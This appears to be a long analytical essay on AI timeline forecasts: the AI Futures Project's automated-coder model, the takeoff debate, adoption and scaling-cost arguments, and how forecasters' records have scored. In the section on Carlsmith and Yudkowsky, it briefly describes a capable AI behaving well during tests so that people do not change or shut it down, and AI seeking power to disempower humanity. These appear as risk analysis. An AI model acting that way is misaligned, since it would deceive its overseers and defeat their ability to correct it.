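Other forecasts extend a measure of AI ability and leave out the inputs. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic projected that "if the trend holds", AI systems could in 2027 complete tasks that take a person weeks. The trend was a doubling of the time horizon roughly every four months. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours in April 2026 would reach two working weeks in early 2027 and about three working months by the end of that year.

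Analysts worried about AI risk don't always trust such projections. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a post from the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, extended a 170-day doubling time to project that AI would be 80% reliable on month-long tasks in about four years. But the post expressed little confidence in extending the trend that far, because growth in computing power would probably slow towards the end of that period, while automated research might speed progress up.

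Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave a chance of about 6% to Anthropic's prediction that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. An analyst can think AI is dangerous and still consider a particular fast forecast very unlikely.

### The AI Futures Project's model

In the model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, growth speeds up once AI automates enough of AI research. The main milestone is the *automated coder*, reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

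AI first takes over more of the coding, which lets researchers run experiments faster. It then improves at *research taste*, the ability to choose experiments worth running. As AI writes more of the code and chooses more of the experiments, algorithms improve faster, which makes AI better at research. In the earlier research equation, this is the case where effort rises with technology.

The group used to estimate when coding would be automated from METR's time horizon. But nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would need, and people disagree about how fast the trend will accelerate. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added estimates based on AI companies' revenue and on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the group subtracts 1 and extrapolates the remainder. In its simplest version:

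months until automated coder = D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an automated coder would provide, and D is the number of months u − 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo's estimates are u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5. The benefit, u − 1, must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months. The table shows how the date, counted from August 2026, depends on u and D.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Automated coder |
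|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | April 2030 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | February 2030 |

The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's survey of its engineers. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower limit, based on a METR study that probably underestimated the benefit because keen AI users were less likely to take part. The ten-month doubling time is only an illustration.

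The doubling time is hard to measure. Anthropic's surveys put uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026, which implies a doubling time of two months. The group lengthens this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was unusually capable. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly out of respect for colleagues' judgement. The two survey figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one was a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one was a geometric mean.

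In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI approaches complete automation of coding. Other assumptions slow progress, including one the AI Futures Project described in a reply to a reader, that growth in computing power and human labour slows in later years. A recent revision also adds a delay for AI training before better algorithms have their full effect, which makes an extremely rapid acceleration less likely.

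The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. The August update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The model had produced 70% and nearly 90% from his inputs, which he thought too confident.

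All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They leave out the chance that governments or companies will slow it down, so they aren't directly comparable with forecasts of what will actually happen.

Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on the time horizon, coding uplift and revenue gave almost the same date. This is mildly reassuring, but the three estimates share much of the same model, including its forecast of effective compute. If effective compute grows more slowly than expected, all three will be wrong in the same direction. The group also acknowledges that it may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views.

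The model predicts a break in the trend of AI progress, but it relies heavily on the assumption that the relation between AI ability and research speed will keep roughly its present form beyond the observed range. In the August update, Lifland forecast a later date than the model did, to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

People who worry about AI also disagree about how much warning trends will give. Paul Christiano expects growth to accelerate through measurable stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the most important change to be hard to see in trend lines drawn beforehand.

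In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. He called this a "slow takeoff", but doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far faster than most XPT superforecasters expected.

He argues that before anyone builds AI that can double the economy in a year, someone will probably build a slightly worse version that can double it in several years. That version would be extremely valuable, so companies would use it.

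After a doubling that takes four years, the next three on Roodman's growth curve take about 2.7, 1.9 and 1.3 years, so the first doubling in under a year begins about six years after the four-year one ends. Christiano's prediction allows for a shorter gap, but smooth acceleration would look roughly like this.

Yudkowsky points to human evolution. Human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees, but only humans can build spacecraft. Someone extrapolating from the tools of early apes would not have predicted this. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, so it could pass through the intermediate stages without producing much technology. AI developers do look for economically useful abilities, and they have strong reasons to exploit each stage.

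*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) criticises Cotra's model on similar grounds. It argues that the computing power needed to reach some ability depends on the method, so a count of the brain's operations is a poor guide to how much AI will need. Astral Codex Ten compares the change Yudkowsky expected to the arrival of aeroplanes, which were impossible to build in 1900 but possible by 1920. A steady percentage improvement in algorithms doesn't describe that kind of change well.

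Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. He concluded that AI would arrive earlier than Cotra forecast, either because deep learning worked sooner or because something replaced it. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* says that critics, including Yudkowsky, often mischaracterised specific parts of Cotra's report, and that her model was only one tool for thinking about when AI might arrive.

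Astral Codex Ten finds that AI progress has so far mostly followed measurable relations between computing power and performance. Growth sped up suddenly twice, in the size of training runs around 2010 and in time horizons around 2024. The blog doesn't consider the 2024 change large enough to count as the shift Yudkowsky described, but it thinks he was right to expect AI sooner than Cotra did.

This record supports Yudkowsky's dates more than his distrust of measurement. AI seems to have advanced quickly through deep learning, and Cotra's approach would have shown this with better estimates of algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo recalls getting a median of about 2030 from Cotra's original spreadsheet when he used inputs he thought more accurate. But Yudkowsky objects that if the same model can produce either 2030 or 2050, forecasters may be choosing inputs to match their intuition.

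Steady progress on one measure can also look sudden on another. Suppose a task consists of equally hard steps, and an AI fails the task if it makes a mistake at any of them. The table shows the chance of completing the whole task.

| Error rate per step | 10-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% |

Someone who tested the AI only on 100-step tasks would see it go from useless to reliable after two equal improvements, but testing it on 10-step tasks as well would have given some warning. This favours Christiano's view when people know which intermediate abilities matter and can test them, and Yudkowsky's when they don't or can't, or when they rely on an indirect measure such as GDP. Yudkowsky has argued that regulation and slow adoption could keep AI's economic effects small until AI is powerful enough to act without permission.

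When the two debated the question in 2021, they struggled to find near-term events on which their predictions differed. Years of smooth progress would do little to settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky's argument allows for smooth progress before the decisive change.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that change will be slower. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect AI to have large effects. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products, people's first use of those products, and the changes that organisations must make to benefit fully. They expect these later steps to take decades, because people, companies and laws change slowly.

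Electricity is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around electric power, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are two years old, but the distinction between trying a tool and relying on it still matters.

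Narayanan and Kapoor argue from regime persistence. They accept that AI may improve quickly but assume that institutions will adopt new technology at about their usual pace.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* disputes that assumption. Personal computers were used in most jobs about 20 years after they became valuable in most jobs. AI has spread faster so far on nearly every measure, including company revenue, so the post suggests ten years as a simple estimate. It adds that AI could help people adopt AI, which would shorten the gap further. Revenue is better evidence of how quickly customers start paying than of how quickly they reorganise their work, so it doesn't refute the lesson from electricity.

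AI companies might also accelerate their research without waiting for others to adopt AI. The AI Futures Project's milestone requires only one company to automate its software engineering. Slow adoption elsewhere could then hold back economic growth without slowing AI research much. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that ability doesn't by itself give an AI system power, because people still decide what it may control.

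Many AI researchers also expect a long gap between ability and use. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey in which the median date for machines to outperform humans at every task was 2047, but the median for full automation of labour was 2116. A survey one year earlier put these dates at 2060 and 2164. The 48-year shift in the automation date suggests that researchers are not confident in it, and changes in wording alone can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years. The survey is therefore good evidence that researchers distinguish ability from use, but weak evidence that the gap will last 69 years.

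### The rising cost of progress

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, focuses on what AI progress costs. *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) examines the relation between computing power and the errors a language model makes when it predicts text. With C for computing power, an influential early estimate was:

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

Halving the error would take about a million (2^20) times as much computing power. AI has still improved quickly because companies have increased computing power enormously. If the relation between computing power and error stays the same but budgets grow more slowly, progress will slow too. In Ord's argument, stable causes are a reason to doubt that the trend will continue.

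In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord makes a related point about *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. When developers began using it heavily for reasoning, it was a small share of training costs, so they could expand it cheaply. If it starts at 1% of the budget, using 100 times as much roughly doubles the total cost, but another 100-fold increase multiplies the total by about 50. Some of the rapid progress since 2024 may therefore have come from an expansion that companies can't afford to repeat.

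One reply is that Ord's formula describes a fixed method, while algorithms keep improving. Astral Codex Ten reports that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and at that rate a millionfold increase takes less than six years. Computing power alone grows 3.6-fold a year, so the same increase takes about 11 years. Small reductions in error can also be very valuable, as they are for the 100-step task.

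AI companies might also earn enough to pay for more computing power. The AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but the Project expects growth to slow soon and assumes five- to sevenfold growth at present. Even that can't last long, because a company that started with $50 billion in annual revenue and grew sixfold a year would, in under five years, be earning more each year than the whole world now produces.

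Ord's opponents largely accept this. Cotra's forecast limits spending to 1% of GDP, and the AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power to slow. They disagree with Ord about timing, especially about whether AI will automate much of its own research before rising costs slow its progress.

### Do sceptics assume the status quo?

The table lists what each position expects to last and what it expects to change.

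| Position | Expected to last | Expected to change |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | Growth in spending, hardware and algorithms, up to a ceiling | The economy, once a transformative model exists |
| AI Futures Project | The relation between AI ability and research speed | The rate of AI progress |
| Christiano | Incentives to build and use each intermediate stage | The rate of economic growth |
| Yudkowsky | The search for better methods, and the advantage of greater intelligence | The methods, and who holds power |
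| Narayanan and Kapoor | The pace at which institutions adopt technology | What AI can do, and eventually most work |
| Ord | The low return on extra computing power | Growth in spending, and so the pace of AI progress |

All of these positions project something from the past, but none assumes that AI will stay as it is. Those who expect faster progress are not necessarily more concerned about the risk. Ord expects rising costs to slow progress, but in *The Precipice* (2020) he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at one in ten. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration expected AI to outperform people at most mental work this century but thought a catastrophe very unlikely.

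The common summary does describe one way of dismissing forecasts. Astral Codex Ten criticises people who argue that things will probably carry on as normal because a model might be wrong. A flawed model can be wrong in either direction, so someone who rejects one still needs a reason to expect normality. Cotra's model, for example, underestimated the speed of AI progress.

### From capability to catastrophe

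In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a probability for each step in a chain from capability to catastrophe, assuming the earlier ones hold. The last column shows the total risk by 2070 if that row's step were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same.

| Step | Probability | Total risk if certain |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and act with advanced abilities becomes feasible | 65% | 7.9% |
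| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 6.4% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% | 7.9% |
| This leads to the disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 12.8% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Carlsmith's original estimates multiply to about 5%, and he later raised his overall figure to more than 10%. Even if trends in AI ability made the first step certain, the original total would rise only to about 8%. Faster progress could also affect later steps, for example by leaving less time for safety research, but that claim needs its own causal argument.

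Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the later steps because they expect people to give AI systems important responsibilities only after the systems have performed reliably in less important ones. A system that pursued its goals in dangerous ways would probably fail early and visibly. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that methods that keep weak systems safe may stop working on much more capable ones. A capable system might also behave well during tests to keep people from changing it or shutting it down.

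The sceptics assume more continuity on this point. They expect an AI's good behaviour at low stakes to remain a useful guide to its behaviour at high stakes, while Yudkowsky expects it to stop being one. A longer record of what AI can do won't show who is right. Tests of whether systems behave differently when they believe nobody is watching would be more informative, though no test can safely give an AI the power to take over.

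## How the assumptions have scored against outcomes

Forecasts for 2070 can't be scored yet, but researchers have scored thousands of shorter-range ones, sometimes alongside simple rules that project the present forward. Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* was the first large study of political forecasting. Tetlock and colleagues report that it used about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, on subjects such as growth in emerging markets and the risk of war between states.

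### Experts against simple rules

Tetlock asked experts to rate three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. Collins gives two examples in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. In one, a government could keep its present position at the next election, strengthen it or lose it. In the other, yearly GDP growth could be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

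Simple rules that predicted a continuation of the recent past beat the experts, and statistical models that combined a series' own history with related variables beat them by far more. The experts did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but barely beat a forecaster who gives every outcome the same probability. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) say in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that experts had trouble beating extrapolated base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

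In Collins's election example, "the recent past will continue" means that the government keeps its position, which is level persistence. In his economic example, it means that growth stays in the same band, which is trend persistence for GDP. Tetlock's results therefore show that persistence rules are hard to beat, but not whether level or trend persistence is the better assumption.

One reason the experts lost is that they expected too much change. The findings listed by CXO Advisory, an investment-research site, include that forecasters overestimated the probability of change and underestimated that of the status quo. An invented example shows how much this can worsen a forecaster's score. Suppose things stay the same half the time, rise a quarter of the time and fall a quarter of the time. The table gives the average Brier score on the scale from 0 to 2.

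| Probability of a fall, no change, a rise | Average score |
|---|---|
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 0.625 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.667 |
| 35%, 30%, 35% | 0.685 |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 1.000 |

A forecaster who slightly favours change scores worse than one who knows nothing, but one who is certain of no change scores worst of all. A persistence rule therefore works here only if it assigns some probability to the other outcomes.

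Thinking through more scenarios can make people overestimate change. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, Tetlock asked some of his experts whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. When he split the question into detailed scenarios, with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions, the probabilities added up to 158% on average. The total was highest, at 209%, among the experts he called *foxes*, who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory and were usually the better forecasters. Even after they adjusted the numbers to add up to 100%, their forecasts were less accurate than before they considered the scenarios.

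The experts had little reason to do their best, because Tetlock promised them anonymity and there was no public competition to win. Collins suspects that they gave many answers without much thought. Forecasters in the later Good Judgment Project had training, teams and better incentives, and the project's best method beat the average of untrained people working alone by 60%. That comparison did not include persistence rules.

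The project's questions were also mostly about the near future. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary participants were 80 days ahead. But on the five-year questions in his earlier work, hardly anyone did much better than chance, and those who did were no more accurate than simple extrapolation.

Knowledge of causes seems to have helped with one kind of long-range forecast. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked people which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers after the last questions resolved in 2022. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time.

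The study deliberately used outcomes that changed in only 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years, so someone who always predicted no change would have been right at least 75% of the time. The specialists did better because they knew which countries were more likely to be exceptions. This is some evidence for regime persistence, but it is limited because the samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude and the forecasters had little time to think.

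### The first results from the XPT

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, including questions on nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares participants with two rules, one that predicted no change and another that extrapolated the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule.

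Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile, so the participants weren't simply bad at forecasting.

The institute says the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. When events are rare, a no-change forecast can score well by luck. Suppose there are 20 questions about unrelated events, each with a true chance of 5%. There is a 36% chance that none of them happens, in which case someone who answered 0% every time gets a perfect score and beats someone who correctly answered 5%.

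When a variable changes slowly, forecasters have little room to improve on a no-change or trend forecast. If it grows by 2% a year, the two forecasts differ by only about 4% after two years, and adjusting either one can easily make it worse.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, but the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. This slightly favors assuming a continuing trend over a fixed level, at least for these questions over two or three years.

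### Too slow for AI, too fast for climate technology

The groups tied overall despite large errors in opposite directions. AI improved much faster than forecasters expected on MATH (mathematics competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). In July 2025, AI also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes.

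| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts forecast all four outcomes better than superforecasters did, but this is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because better language models contributed to all four. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 using the experts', so the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If one advance had caused all four, the chance of all four could be as high as the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The results would then favour the experts by less than 4 to 1.

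Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

Experts predicted faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their better results on AI could therefore reflect general optimism about technology as well as a better understanding of AI.

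No-change forecasts would also have had very different results in the two fields. Assuming a fixed level of carbon capture would have been wrong by at most 0.01 million tonnes, unless capture had shrunk since 2022. For the Olympiad, the same assumption would have wrongly predicted that AI would still not have won gold by July 2025. A score averaged over both fields is therefore weak evidence of how well either rule works for AI.

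### Steinhardt's contest

Steinhardt ran a separate contest, which also included MATH and MMLU. In August and September 2021, forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any AI would have on four tests by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a $5,000 prize fund.

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions.

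Forecasts for the other two tests were closer. Forecasters somewhat underestimated AI's progress at recognising actions in videos and somewhat overestimated its progress at recognising images altered to fool it.

The MATH result also depended heavily on the date, because the language model Minerva set the new record on the day the question resolved. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) puts the earlier record at about 7%. If the question had resolved a day earlier, a no-change forecast would have been almost exactly right and the Hypermind forecast about 6 points too high. After Minerva, the no-change forecast was 43 points too low and the Hypermind forecast 38 points too low.

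Hypermind limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter on some questions, which made some misses look worse. But forecasters without that limit were also surprised. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score. The group gave only about a 25% chance that AI would score higher by 2026 than it actually did in 2022.

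There was too little history of MATH scores to extrapolate a trend with confidence, but a different reference class might have helped. A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how quickly scores rise after researchers introduce a new test. On LAMBADA, which asks a model to predict the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader acknowledged the benefit of hindsight, and one test is too few to establish a base rate. Still, averaging the growth of scores on many new tests would have been a better starting point than assuming the MATH score would stay near its level at the time.

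Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022. For MATH, he looked at general trends and listed specific improvements researchers might make, such as training larger models and improving their step-by-step reasoning. He thought these improvements could easily add 14 points. The forecast was partly a regime forecast, because it assumed that techniques that had helped before would help again. The table compares his estimate with two simpler methods, starting from Minerva's 50.3%. The actual score in June 2023 was 69.6%.

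| Method | Forecast for June 2023 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 19 points too low |
| Repeat the previous year's gain | 93.7% | 24 points too high |
| Add the improvements Steinhardt listed | About 64% | About 5 points too low |

The comparison shows that even when AI is improving quickly, repeating the previous year's gain can predict scores less accurately than assuming no change. But repeating one year's gain is a poor version of trend persistence, because one year is a very short record and a test score can't rise above 100%.

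Steinhardt's full forecast was better than any of these methods. The actual score was slightly below his median, at the 41st percentile of his distribution. His reasoning was only partly right, though. He expected only some of the improvements he listed to happen, but most did, and he forgot that newer models would also train on more data. His MMLU forecast also did reasonably well, while Hypermind's was far too low for the second year in a row. Steinhardt notes that two successful forecasts are a small sample.

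Some XPT participants knew about Steinhardt's contest, and one cited its first year as a warning not to underestimate progress. In the tournament's early stage, superforecasters' 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, because they had failed to predict Minerva. They later raised their forecasts, but the final ones were still too low.

### The cost of training

The XPT's forecasts of training costs also seem to have been too low. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives medians for 2024 of $35 million from superforecasters and $60 million from experts. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 is $60 million. The forecasts were of the record cost, which can't fall, so if Epoch AI's estimate is right, the record had already passed the superforecasters' median a year before the question's deadline.

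The gap may be much larger. Metaculus' *Most expensive AI training run by year* records a final result of 178 for one year. If this means $178 million in 2024, the superforecasters' median was too low by a factor of about five and the experts' by a factor of three. These factors are rough, because estimates also depend on which costs they include.

Both of the simple arguments that XPT teams discussed would have led to poor forecasts of that figure. A forecast that the cost would stay at around $10 million would have been too low by a factor of 18. The older trend implied a cost of at least $200 million by 2021, which was at least three years too early. Costs kept growing, but more slowly than in the previous decade.

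The starting value affected longer forecasts too. The fastest spending growth in the superforecasters' range was 11% a year. At that rate, a cost of $35 million in 2024 wouldn't reach $178 million until about 2040.

### A forecast that was too fast

Forecasters who expect rapid AI progress can also be wrong. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, AI takes over coding and then AI research, and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantifiable measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

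If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, a change that the scenario expected to take a year would take about eighteen months. The period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of falling within 2027. The AI Futures Project expects it to come later than this calculation suggests, because it expects growth in computing power and human labour to slow. That adjustment leaves out any acceleration from AI doing research.

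A forecast can overestimate the pace of progress considerably and still be more accurate than a forecast of no change. Suppose the scenario had predicted a fourfold improvement in some ability. At 65% of the predicted pace, on a logarithmic scale, the actual improvement would be about 2.5-fold. The scenario would be too high by a factor of 1.6, while a no-change forecast would be too low by a factor of 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, the no-change forecast is closer only if progress is less than half as fast as predicted. The same condition applies when a forecast extends a past trend and the trend then slows.

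The grade depends on how one averages the predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives 58% to 66% when it averages over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the graders think this is a worse measure. They were also grading their own work, which gave them some freedom in scoring unclear results.

Some of the error came from the starting point. The AI Futures Project says it overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, because METR's study of software developers hadn't come out yet. Other predictions were too low. One of the graders said in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario and had moved further ahead since the grading.

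These results test the early part of the scenario, before AI automates most research. The more important prediction is that progress will speed up sharply after that. Slower progress in 2025 makes the scenario's dates less likely, but it doesn't show how strong the later acceleration will be.

More recent forecasts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) looks back at predictions from mid-January. By early March, the forecast for the 50% time horizon on software tasks already seemed clearly too conservative. So even people who follow AI closely and take its risks seriously don't always err in the same direction.

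### From short-term scores to long-term risk

AI forecasts are hard to score fairly because researchers choose which tests to include. They often design a new test to be difficult for current models, since they learn little from a test that models already pass. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. Scores on such tests have a lot of room to rise, so no-change forecasts may do worse on them than on AI abilities in general. Once scores approach 100%, no-change forecasts will do better on the same tests, even if AI is still improving quickly.

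It would be more useful to know whether accurate short-term forecasters also judge long-term risk better. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

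This result doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging long-term risk. Luck strongly affects a score based on only 38 questions, which weakens the score's correlation with anything else. Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in scores comes from skill. The expected observed correlation would then be 0.15. With 169 participants, the standard error is about 0.08, so a correlation of that size would not be statistically significant about half the time.

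Even if forecasters' accuracy correlated strongly with low estimates of extinction risk, that accuracy might come from assuming that things change slowly, which worked for most of the resolved questions. Their record would then be a good reason to trust them about similar questions, but a much weaker reason to trust them about a technology that might change the conditions under which the assumption worked.

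The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't, because both groups thought that outcome very likely.
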